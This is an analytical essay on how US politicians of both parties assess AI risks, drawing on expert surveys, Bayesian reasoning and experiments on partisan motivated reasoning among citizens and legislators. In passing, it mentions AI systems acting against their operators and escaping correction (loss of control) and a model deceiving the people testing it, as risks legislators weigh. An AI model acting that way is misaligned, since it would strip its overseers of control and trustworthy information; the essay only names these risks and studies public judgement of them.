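# How US Politicians of Both Parties Judge AI Risks, and How Partisanship Affects Their Judgement

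## What it means for a legislator to judge AI risk rationally

Members of both parties have introduced bills on artificial intelligence (AI) in Congress and in state legislatures, and AI companies lobby on those bills. Politicians disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. As with other technologies, one can ask whether elected officials base their views of the risk on evidence or on party loyalty, the wish for re-election and pressure from industry. The question is harder to answer than usual for AI because the worst harms that people warn of have not happened, and the people who know the technology best disagree about how likely those harms are.

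In September 2026, people in the AI industry publicly warned about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some feared that AI could wipe out humanity. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, replied that such fears were overstated and said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wanted more than self-regulation. Roll Call reported that he pointed to his bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, which would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers including loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it.

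Two legislators of the same party encountered the same warnings and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Those conclusions alone can't show that either of them reasoned badly, because a person can dismiss a warning after studying the subject thoroughly, or accept it because a friend did.

### The risks in play

"AI risk" covers several worries, and a legislator may take one seriously but not another. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for instance to write malware or design a weapon. Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. At its extreme it is an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. Other worries include lost jobs, harm to children who use chatbots and other AI products, and the United States falling behind China.

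For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked among the most severe risks. Even when the experts assumed practical safeguards, they gave inequality and unemployment more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

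Competition between developers or states tied for the highest average severity on that list, because competitors may release unsafe systems to get ahead. Johnson instead saw danger in slowing down. With a moratorium on AI development, he said, "we will lose our edge to China." Racing and losing the race can both be dangerous, which is one reason a legislator's worry about China is a poor guide to how much he worries about AI itself.

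### Four tests

From here on, a judgement of a risk counts as rational if it passes four tests: it responds to evidence, it does not depend on irrelevant cues, it does not depend on wording, and it is in proportion to the likelihood and size of the harm.

A legislator passes the evidence test if their belief changes in response to new evidence. Someone who doubted that an AI system could evade its operators should doubt it less after reading a well-documented case. Someone who expected a disaster by a certain date should be less worried if the date passes without one. Applying this test requires at least two statements by the same person, one from before the new evidence and one from after.

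The messenger test checks whether a legislator's belief stays the same when a different person delivers the same message. When the belief changes, the likely reason is often a party cue, a signal of where a party or its leader stands, which people may use in place of examining the issue. It is sensible to trust a virologist over a senator on viruses, because expertise and honesty are relevant to whether a claim is true, while a party label mostly is not. A legislator who believes a warning from a Republican engineer but rejects it from an equally qualified Democratic one fails the test. One likely cause is partisan motivated reasoning, weighing evidence by whether its conclusion suits one's party.

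The wording test changes how a risk is described while keeping the messenger the same. A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by how someone describes the same matter, for example as "one chance in ten of disaster" rather than "nine chances in ten that all goes well". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that surveys of AI researchers show significant framing effects, with different phrasings of similar questions producing substantially different forecasts. It would therefore be unfair to expect wording to have no effect on a member of Congress, and more useful to compare how far the member's judgement shifts with how far other people's does.

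Finally, judging risk rationally requires proportion. ISO 31000, an international risk management standard that Saeri and colleagues cite, advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and to spend effort accordingly. A legislator can fail to do this by focusing on a vivid harm that is small and rare, or by dismissing a huge harm as improbable without multiplying its impact by its likelihood.

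A legislator can pass some of these tests and fail others. A dogmatist who decided years ago that AI is harmless, or that it is certain to kill us, will easily pass the messenger and wording tests because nothing changes his mind. Steadiness is therefore weak evidence of rationality unless there is also evidence that the legislator learns.

### Belief, preference and re-election

Politicians' statements about AI often mix risk beliefs, policy preferences and electoral calculations. A risk belief is an estimate of what might happen and how likely it is. A policy preference is a view about what the law should do, and it depends on what a rule would cost, whether it would work and how large a role the person wants government to have. An electoral calculation is a judgement about what voters, donors and party leaders will reward.

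Johnson's remarks combine a belief about risk with an argument about a remedy within a few sentences. He believes the industry's fears are overstated, and he argues that a moratorium would hand an advantage to China. He could make the argument about China even if he thought the danger was severe. Electoral calculation is harder to detect because few politicians announce it, but they have an incentive to do it. *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, cites an October 2026 poll which found that most US voters thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough. A member who read that poll might back a safety bill without having formed any view of AI.

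Answering to voters is part of a legislator's job, so this isn't improper, but it makes a vote poor evidence of what the legislator believes.

### A worked example

Suppose two legislators agree that AI carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the cost, or $10 billion a year. A bill that halved the chance would reduce the expected loss by $5 billion a year. The legislators disagree only about how much the bill would cost in compliance and delayed products.

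| | Legislator A | Legislator B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss if it happens | $10 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Expected loss per year | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Yearly saving from the rule | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Yearly cost of the rule | $3 billion | $20 billion |
| Net yearly value of the rule | +$2 billion | −$15 billion |
| Vote | For | Against |

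A and B hold the same belief about the risk, though a newspaper would probably describe A as worried about AI and B as complacent. The rule is worth its cost if half the yearly chance, multiplied by $10 trillion, exceeds that cost. This requires a yearly chance above 0.06% by A's figures and above 0.4% by B's. If both legislators put the chance between those two numbers, they will vote against each other even if their estimates are identical. B's estimate would have to quadruple before B supported the rule.

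B's $20 billion figure still needs to be examined, since it may come from a careful estimate or from a lobbyist's handout. The four tests apply to beliefs about cost as well as beliefs about danger.

The example's numbers are invented but not absurd. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs panels of experts and "superforecasters" (people with a proven record of accurate prediction), asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population by 2100. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Spread evenly over the years, that is roughly 0.03% to 0.14% a year, for a harm far larger than the one in the example. The size of the harm matters as much as the chance, and vague words can obscure it. The top category of the severity scale in MIT FutureTech's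 *Severity likelihood heatmap* runs from financial losses of $100 billion to more than $10 trillion, so two people who both fear a "catastrophe" may differ a hundredfold in the losses they expect.

Expected value also leaves out some considerations, most importantly whether a loss can be reversed. A certain loss of $10 billion every year has the same expected value as a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $10 trillion, but a government can budget for the certain loss. An economy might recover even from losing $10 trillion, whereas extinction is permanent. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares arguments made on a long-running podcast and shows disagreement over whether AI failures would be recoverable. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI is uncontrollable, both regard extinction as unacceptable.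 LeCun holds that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough and will follow this one. Yampolskiy answers that an existential risk allows no second chance.

Legislators have a reason to act early against a possible AI catastrophe because it would be irreversible, while Congress can repeal a bad rule. Opponents of regulation can reply that losing the lead over China might be just as hard to reverse, and that argument should be judged on its merits.

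The arithmetic also doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats it as a normative question how high a probability of AI catastrophe, or p(doom), a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth. Two people with the same estimates can answer it differently. Who bears the harm matters too. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' panel judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers and governments.

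### Experts disagree as well

Legislators can't be graded by how close they come to the right probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is no agreed probability. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, probably because the models reproduce published surveys and share training data. A congressional aide who asks a chatbot will therefore get the impression of a consensus that researchers have not reached.

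Individual estimates of AI risk are hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, gave more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, but the cited statement gives no time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many experts give no time frame, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or something broader.

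Expert panels that define catastrophe carefully still give different estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion by the end of 2050, and placed about a quarter of that chance by the end of 2031, which implies roughly 15% by then. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a 21.5% chance, over roughly the same period, of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities alone, with a threshold of a million deaths or the same $100 billion. Their definition also included civilisation-scale harm to things like democratic norms, which may explain part of the gap.

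Track records don't settle the question either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 short-range questions from a 2022 tournament and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a structured debate it held in 2023 between 11 sceptics and 11 worried forecasters. Koçak and colleagues note that months of such work produced little convergence.

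Their own study suggests why. They used language models to break down the podcast arguments and identify the disagreement underlying each clash over existential risk. About 40% of these underlying disagreements were about cause and effect and 26% were about forecasts, while only 19% were about present facts and 11% about values. In the debate over jobs, forecasts alone made up nearly half. Podcast guests are not a random sample, and what people say on air may differ from what persuaded them. But if the pattern holds for legislators, two of them could accept every current fact about AI and still disagree about what will happen next. Evidence can narrow that disagreement over time, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens.

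Some experts share Johnson's view that the danger is "overstated". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 43% thought catastrophic risks generally overstated, while 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so some evidently thought both. The least worried were also the least familiar with basic ideas from AI safety research. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and the shares may well have changed after nearly two years of fast progress since publication. Still, a legislator who calls the danger overstated is within the range of expert opinion, and so is one who puts it at 20%. Certainty in either direction is harder to defend. It is fairer to judge views in between by how well they meet the four tests than by the number itself.

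### Who can pass a law, before and after January 2027

Most bills in Congress start in a committee, whose chair comes from the majority party and largely controls which bills advance. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee handles much of the AI legislation. Committees also hold hearings and can compel witnesses to testify. Ending debate on a Senate bill usually takes 60 of the 100 senators, though a simple majority can then pass it. The president can veto a bill that both chambers have passed, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

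Republicans control both chambers of Congress until 3 January 2027, with a Senate majority of 53 to 47. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. They will hold about 255 of the 435 House seats, according to an estimate reported in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026), and 56 Senate seats, including two held by senators who caucus with them (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). They will also gain subpoena power (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). President Donald Trump, a Republican who opposes mandatory rules for AI, keeps the veto for the rest of his term.

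Even if every Democrat votes for it, an AI bill will need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto will take 11 Republican senators and about 35 House Republicans if every member votes. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to one of the bills that Congress must pass every year.

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject, makes votes even harder to interpret. One bipartisan House bill would require developers of large frontier models to publish safety frameworks and suspend state laws on AI development for three years. A member might oppose it because she thinks the danger is small and the paperwork burdensome, or because she thinks the danger is serious and wants states to be free to act.

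## How party identity can distort judgement of a new technology

Almost no member of Congress can check whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon or could evade its operators, so members rely on staff, colleagues, experts, lobbyists and party leaders. Everyone relies on others for subjects outside their expertise, and it often works well. But party identity can interfere by changing whom a person listens to, how strictly they check what they hear, or what they think the subject is about. Psychologists and political scientists have studied these effects mostly in ordinary citizens, and they disagree about how much of what they found is irrational.

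### From a party's position to a person's belief

The simplest way party identity can distort judgement is through cues from party leaders. Suppose a voter who has never thought about licensing frontier models hears that her party's leaders oppose it. She infers that they share her values, have looked into the matter more than she has, and found something wrong with it, so she adopts their position without looking at any evidence herself. President Trump gave Republicans such a cue in September 2026, when he called AI danger a hoax.

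Party cues can strongly influence people's opinions. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* reviews several studies of this effect. In one, people, including strong ideologues, followed their party leader whether the leader took a liberal or a conservative position. In another, by Hill and Huber, people who learned how each party had voted on a bill in Congress moved their own opinions towards their party's side. A cue can help a voter judge whether a bill is good, because the answer depends partly on values she shares with her party, but it is a much poorer guide to whether an AI model can deceive the people testing it.

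Partisan motivated reasoning begins later, once a person has some evidence. When a safety report's conclusion embarrasses her party, she looks for flaws and finds some, because every report has them. She would have read only the summary if the conclusion had pleased her. She may sincerely believe that she applies the same standard either way.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his collaborators developed a related theory called cultural cognition, which starts from people's values instead of their party. The researchers place people on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist (people should look after themselves) to communitarian (society should look after its members). In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, Kahan doubts that many people define themselves by ideology. But people tend to have ties with others who share their values, so political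 outlook is a decent proxy for the groups they belong to.

According to the theory, a risk first becomes associated with one group's way of life. Individualists, for instance, value commerce, and concern about industrial hazards implies restricting it. Accepting or denying the risk then becomes a sign of membership, and people assess the evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with their group. This may benefit an ordinary citizen, because one voter's mistake about AI has almost no effect on the technology, while disagreeing with friends and colleagues can harm that voter. Legislators face the same social pressure, but their mistakes can become law.

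The public tends to associate certain issues with one party and to trust that party more on them, a pattern called issue ownership. It can take effect before anyone has presented evidence. Americans have tended to trust Republicans more on national security and Democrats more on health care and the environment, and AI raises issues of both kinds. Describing AI as a race with China gives Republicans more authority, while talking about discrimination or the power that data centres use gives Democrats more. Politicians therefore have a reason to describe AI in terms that favour their own party, and a listener who hears only one description may never consider the risks that the other would have raised.

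### What Bayes' rule allows

When Democrats and Republicans hear the same warning and draw different conclusions, it is tempting to say that at least one side is being irrational. That doesn't follow. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how a belief should change with evidence, shows why:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose two legislators each start with a 5% belief that some AI danger is real, or odds of 1 to 19, and hear the same expert warn about it. The first trusts the expert and thinks she is four times as likely to give the warning if the danger is real as if it is not, a ratio of 4. The second suspects she would give it almost regardless of whether the danger is real, so his ratio is only 1.2.

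| | Legislator who trusts the expert | Legislator who distrusts her |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | 80% | 60% |
| Chance of a warning if it is not | 20% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 1.2 |
| Belief before | 5% | 5% |
| Belief after one warning | 17% | 6% |
| Belief after three independent warnings | 77% | 8% |

The first legislator's odds rise to 4 to 19, or about 17%, and the second's to 1.2 to 19, or about 6%. After three such warnings from different experts they are almost 70 percentage points apart, although they started from the same place, heard the same things and made no error of arithmetic. (Three is generous. Warnings from people who work together and read one another's papers are not independent, and should count for less.)

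If the second legislator is at fault, it is for how he arrived at 1.2. His distrust of the expert is reasonable if she has raised false alarms before. If he distrusts her only because she is a Democrat, he fails the messenger test, even though his later arithmetic is correct.

A clearer failure occurs when the ratio depends on whether the conclusion is welcome. Suppose two equally careful reports come out, one concluding that a model is dangerous and the other that it is safe. Someone who gives each a ratio of 4 in its own direction still puts the probability of danger at 5%. A legislator who would rather not regulate gives the reassuring report the full 4 but the alarming one only 1.2, and falls to 1.6%. A colleague who would like to regulate does the reverse and rises to 15%. The two have moved further apart after reading balanced evidence, and each can cite a report that supports their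 view.

*Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto, 2019) makes the same distinction. Under Bayes' rule, people combine new evidence with their prior belief, but the rule doesn't specify how to work out the likelihood ratio. If people judge evidence only by whether it fits what they already think, no evidence can correct them.

However, the ratio may properly depend on the conclusion when the source has an interest in it. A company that admits its own product is dangerous is usually more believable than one that calls its product safe. A sceptic can answer that AI companies gain from alarming talk, because it makes their products sound powerful or invites rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Both arguments are about the speaker's motives, which a legislator can check, but a rational listener must not let their own motives set the ratio.

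It is hard to separate what people want from what they expect, because the two usually go together. Elections make this easier, since many people expect their preferred candidate to lose. *The Heart Trumps the Head* describes an experiment around the 2016 presidential election with about 800 supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. The experimenters recorded whom each person wanted to win and whom they expected to win, then gave them new evidence about the result. People responded more strongly to evidence that favoured the candidate they wanted. This is about as close as an experiment has come to directly observing people weigh evidence irrationally because of what they want, though the question was about who would win and not about a risk.

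### Experiments on unfamiliar technologies

AI resembles nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, in the years when few people had heard of it. Polls had found that the few Americans who knew about nanotechnology tended to like it, and some commentators expected the rest to like it too as they learned more. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (Kahan and colleagues, 2009) tested that expectation on 1,862 people. Some received no information, and others read a balanced account of possible risks and benefits.

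After reading a balanced account of nanotechnology, hierarchical individualists tended to think its benefits outweighed its risks, while egalitarian communitarians tended to think the opposite. People who knew more about nanotechnology were more likely to approve of it, but their knowledge had probably not caused their approval, because people who liked technology in general had both read about nanotechnology and liked it. The Cultural Cognition Project concludes in its summary that people's predispositions guide both what information they seek and how they interpret it.

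The experiment suggests that briefings alone may not bring legislators to agree about AI. It is weaker evidence of irrationality, because the researchers measured people's final beliefs, and the table above shows how these can diverge without any error. Someone with good reason to think that companies usually control their hazards will learn less from a list of possible hazards than someone with good reason to doubt it.

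Druckman and Bolsen's 2011 experiments on carbon nanotubes and genetically modified food tracked opinions over time, so they came closer to showing how judgement becomes distorted. Facts influenced people's first opinions no more than their values did, and adding facts to an argument barely strengthened it. Once people had formed a clear opinion, they interpreted new facts as supporting it. If the same holds for AI, whoever reaches a legislator first has a large advantage.

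Neither of these studies depended on a party label, but Bolsen, Druckman and Cook used one in a 2014 experiment on support for an energy law. Participants learned that one of the parties had endorsed the law, and they supported it more when that party was their own. The effect was weaker when the researchers explicitly asked people to form an accurate opinion, or when the law had some supporters in both parties. The second result is encouraging for AI bills with sponsors from both parties, although bipartisan support is itself a cue, and people may follow it without thinking any harder about the law.

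How large are such effects? Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, combined 51 experiments in which people judged virtually identical material that either suited their politics or didn't. They expressed each result as a correlation, *r*, where 0 means no bias and 1 means that political fit completely determined the ratings. Here are four of the experiments that dealt with technology, the environment or health:

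| Topic | What the researchers varied | People compared | Overall bias (*r*) | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food irradiation | Which party backed the policy | 166 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Energy law (Bolsen, Druckman and Cook) | Which party backed the law | 153 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Global warming | Which side the content favoured | 1,062 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Zika virus | Which side the content favoured | 1,391 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

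Even the largest of these effects, 0.36, means that political fit accounted for about 13% of the variation in people's ratings. That is enough to matter in a close vote, but most of the variation came from other factors. The two largest effects come from the experiments with party labels, but those experiments also had the smallest samples, so the comparison is unreliable.

Advance warnings may also help limit politicization. *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (Bolsen and Druckman, 2015) reports nationally representative survey experiments on hydraulic fracturing and carbon nanotubes, in which some participants were warned that others would try to politicize the science. The warnings weakened the effect of later politicization and made people more responsive to information about what scientists agreed on. This remedy is limited for AI because scientists agree on some facts about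 present systems but not on the probability of catastrophe.

### Experiments on AI

During the 2024 election campaign, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke directly tested whether party identity affects how people judge deceptive uses of AI (*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, 2025). They recruited 4,451 Americans in roughly equal groups of Democrats, Republicans and independents. A third of each group read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, another third read about deceptive uses by Republican candidates, and the rest read nothing. The researchers expected people to excuse their own party and punish the other, a form of motivated reasoning.

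Democrats and Republicans who read about deception by their own party saw it as a violation of campaign norms, so they probably weren't explaining it away. But they liked their party no less afterwards. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that loyalty protected the parties. I think that is at best a partial explanation, because independents didn't mark down either party, and partisans didn't mark down their opponents. People may have already assumed that both parties do this, in which case the accusation told them little about either one.

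The effect on views of AI itself was larger. In a separate experiment with 1,985 people, 38% of those who read about deceptive campaign uses of AI agreed that the development and use of powerful AI systems should pause immediately, compared with 29% of those who read nothing. In the party experiment, Democrats' support for such a pause rose whichever party the deception came from, so on this question they passed a version of the messenger test.

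The respondents were worse at keeping a sense of proportion. Fake videos and robocalls do real harm, but they are weak evidence about whether all powerful AI should stop. Yet a short text about one vivid misuse raised support for halting AI, the most drastic remedy offered, by nine percentage points, and party loyalty played no part. In the comparison group, 39% of Republicans favoured a halt, compared with 28% of Democrats. The sample was not representative and AI has changed a lot since June 2024, so neither result is a reliable guide to current opinion. They do suggest that wariness of AI was not yet tied to one party.

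Another experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang 2026), was registered in August 2026 and is under way or has recently ended. The 600 to 800 planned participants first state what they expect AI to do. Some then reflect on an economic group they belong to, some on a cultural group, and some on neither, after which everyone divides $100 among four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. Because participants state their expectations before thinking about their identity, the trial can show whether identity changes which consequences they want to address, but not whether it changes how likely they think those consequences are. Wang calculates that a sample of this size would reliably detect a difference between the two identity groups' responses only if it were at least about half a standard deviation, which is a lot to expect from a few minutes'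 reflection. The registry entry, dated 6 September, contains no results; data collection was due to end on 1 November.

### Is one party more biased?

Democrats and Republicans are each fairly sure that the other party is more biased. When Ditto and colleagues surveyed 951 visitors to a psychology website, both groups rated the other party's average supporter as much more biased than their own party's.

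The 51 experiments, with 18,815 participants in all, found similar average bias in liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255), a difference well within chance. But individual studies varied widely, and the researchers estimated that the true gap on a particular topic could plausibly be as large as about 0.175 in either direction, which is large compared with the average bias of 0.245. One party could therefore still be clearly more biased about AI, and the average doesn't show which. Published studies also found about twice as much bias as unpublished ones (0.27 against 0.14), so the overall level may be somewhat inflated, though the balance between the parties was similar in both.

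In *False Equivalence* (2019), Baron and Jost disputed this conclusion. They argued that the original experimenters had picked topics likely to provoke both sides equally, which would hide a real difference between them. They also argued that judging new information in light of prior beliefs is rational, so the experiments had not measured irrational bias. In their view, other research shows that habits of careful thinking are more common among liberals.

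Ditto defends the choice of topics by arguing that most of the experimenters were not comparing the parties and had no stake in finding them equally biased, and that the topics ranged from gun control to medical marijuana. No one can define a representative sample of all political questions anyway. I find this mostly convincing, but the list leans towards old and bitter disputes, while AI is a newer issue and so far not among the most bitter.

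Ditto points out that the meta-analysis left out studies that measured only general attitudes and kept those in which people judged the quality or acceptability of the material itself. This doesn't settle the argument about rationality, because it can sometimes be reasonable for people to rate the same research methods as better when the result fits their views. A surprising result is some evidence of a bad method, even when nobody can see the flaw. If a stranger's thermometer reads 60°C in a snowstorm, it is sensible to conclude that the thermometer is broken. This reasoning becomes an error when someone takes it so far that no result could ever count against their prior belief, and a questionnaire rating doesn't show how far someone would take it.

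Later work has not settled whether one side is more biased than the other. The stronger bias that Trump's supporters seemed to show in the 2016 election experiment disappeared on inspection, because far more of Clinton's supporters already felt certain that she would win and so could not become more confident on hearing good news. *A four-level model of political polarization over science* finds no consensus on whether liberals are as ready as conservatives to reject science that clashes with their identity.

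Even if two groups are equally biased, one can also hold more false beliefs because it encounters worse information. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* cites an estimate that over 90% of articles from "fake news" sites before the 2016 election favoured Trump. Such an imbalance would produce more false beliefs on the right even if everyone reasoned equally well. On AI, either party could encounter worse information, or there could be little difference. It is therefore fair to start by assuming that Republicans and Democrats are about equally prone to bias, and to expect evidence specific to AI from anyone who claims otherwise on that subject.

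### The case against strong motivated reasoning

In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raise a deeper objection to the two standard experimental designs in this field. In the first, researchers describe a study to participants and vary only its conclusion. In the second, they describe a policy and vary only which party supports it. Every experiment in the meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues uses one of these designs (24 use the first and 27 the second), so the objection applies to nearly all the evidence on the size of partisan bias.

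Each switch is hard to interpret because it changes two things at once. A different conclusion may be less welcome, which gives the reader a motive to reject it, but it may also just be less expected. A different sponsor changes which party the reader would be supporting, but it also gives her information about the policy. If Democrats in Congress back an AI bill that a newspaper sums up in one sentence, a Republican can reasonably guess that the full text contains things she would dislike. Tappin and colleagues argue that researchers often can't use these designs to distinguish motivated reasoning from ordinary inference, not that motivated reasoning never happens.

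A better test uses a party cue and an argument that favor opposite conclusions. For example, a voter might hear a good argument for testing frontier models and also learn that her party's leader opposes such testing. If loyalty distorts her reasoning, the argument should move her less than it would have if she had not known the leader's position. If she treats the two as separate pieces of evidence, the argument should move her just as far, but the leader's opposition should move her back. By Bayes' rule, if the argument doubles her odds that testing is a good idea and the cue halves them, she ends up where she started and seems immune to the argument, even though it had its full effect.

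*Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, 2023) tested whether cues from Trump and Joe Biden made people less receptive to 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues. The cues shifted people's attitudes, but the messages were about as persuasive to people who knew that their leader disagreed as to people who did not. This pattern was consistent across issues and demographic groups. *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, by Brailey and Kelly, reran the analysis and found that the results held up. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, Rand concludes that arguments and evidence can still change minds, "even if only a little bit at a time."

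This is the strongest evidence against the view that partisans can't take in the other side's arguments. I give it more weight than the older experiments because it isolates the step where the distortion is supposed to occur. The researchers acknowledge its limits. Participants learned only a leader's position, whereas outside a survey people also hear talking points and sympathetic commentators. The finding also doesn't show that cues are harmless. A voter who treats her leader's word as evidence about a fact the leader knows nothing about has made a mistake, even if she then listens fairly to everyone else.

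Tone may also affect how people respond to counterarguments. *The Fairest Test* describes an experiment that gave each participant counterarguments built from that person's own beliefs and concerns. Mild counterarguments weakened people's attitudes and made them less certain, while vitriolic ones hardened their positions, a backfire that theories of motivated reasoning predict. Awareness of party influence may help reduce it. In an experiment by Diogo Ferrari, summarised in National Affairs' *Changing parties*, the party cue had less effect on partisans who had learned that people tend to take a position because their party does.

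How much party identity distorts people's judgement of AI will depend partly on how politicians behave. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) found that when party leaders were polarized, people relied more on party endorsements and less on the substance of the arguments, so a weak argument with the right endorsement could persuade them more than a strong one without it. Voters are therefore more likely to judge an AI bill on its merits if it has sponsors from both parties than if the same bill comes after a year of party-line votes.

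## Experiments on elected officials

Legislators could judge risks better than ordinary citizens because they have advisers, work with policy evidence for a living, and can harm many people if they make mistakes. But they could also judge risks worse, because they tend to hold stronger opinions than the average voter and rivals attack them for changing their minds. *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) compared the factual beliefs of US government officials with those of the public. The officials knew more, but the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' factual beliefs was at least as wide among officials as among the public.

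To find out how officials respond to new evidence, which a survey like this can't show, researchers have to change the evidence or how they present it and see whether the answers change.

### Common errors of judgement

*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) tested serving legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel on four decision problems. The legislators answered on tablets or laptops during face-to-face interviews, and citizens of the same countries answered the same questions online. 155 legislators completed the disease problem, and up to 382 completed the others. The figures below come from the paper's supporting materials.

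| Problem | Measure | Legislators | Citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak, described in lives saved | Chose the gamble | 41% | 36% |
| Disease outbreak, described in deaths | Chose the gamble | 80% | 71% |
| Loan programme that has lost money | Voted to extend it | 84% | 71% |
| Two economic plans, one already in force | Kept the existing plan | 67% | 64% |
| Community centre: $10 million soon, or more in two years | Average sum that made waiting worthwhile | $14.3 million | $14.6 million |

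In the classic version of the disease problem, an outbreak threatens 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. In the alternative wording, 400 people will certainly die under the first programme. The choice is the same, but legislators were 39 percentage points more likely to choose the riskier programme when they read about deaths. Citizens shifted by 35 points, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

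Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians are "as or more subject" to such errors, but their figures better support the claim that politicians and citizens are equally subject to them. Legislators were only slightly more attached to the existing economic plan than citizens were, and the difference came from Canada, where the sample had far too few members of the governing Conservative party.

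Only the loan problem showed a large difference between legislators and citizens. The government had invested $500 million and was either $50 million or $200 million short of getting it back. The department in charge wanted another $100 million and projected that this would recover both the shortfall and the new money. In Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018), Sheffer and Loewen attribute legislators' greater willingness to pay to the sunk-cost fallacy, which is persisting with something because of the money already spent on it. But anyone who believed the projection had a good reason to vote yes, since $100 million would bring back at least $150 million. Legislators were also no more willing to continue after the larger loss (81%) than after the smaller one (86%). They may instead have trusted the department's forecast more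 than citizens did.

### Danish councillors and unwelcome numbers

In November 2014, Danish researchers tested whether politicians misread evidence that contradicts their politics, which none of those four problems tested. They emailed all 2,445 of the country's city councillors, and 954 took part. Some councillors saw invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools and had to say which school did better. The figures were raw numbers, so the councillors had to work out that 84% of parents were satisfied with one school and 75% with the other. Others did the same exercise with two suppliers of road maintenance.

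When the suppliers had the neutral names A and B, about three-quarters of the councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. Other councillors saw the same numbers with one supplier labelled public and the other private, a distinction Danish parties have long fought over. Between 84% and 98% of those whose preferred kind of supplier had done better answered correctly, compared with only 38% to 61% of those whose preference the numbers most contradicted. A sample of 1,006 Danish citizens showed a bias of roughly the same size.

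This result is harder to excuse than most from experiments on citizens, because the councillors only had to say what the displayed numbers showed. A councillor could believe that private schools are generally worse and still see that this one had happier parents. However, the survey did not allow "don't know" as an answer, so councillors who found the arithmetic difficult may have guessed from experience.

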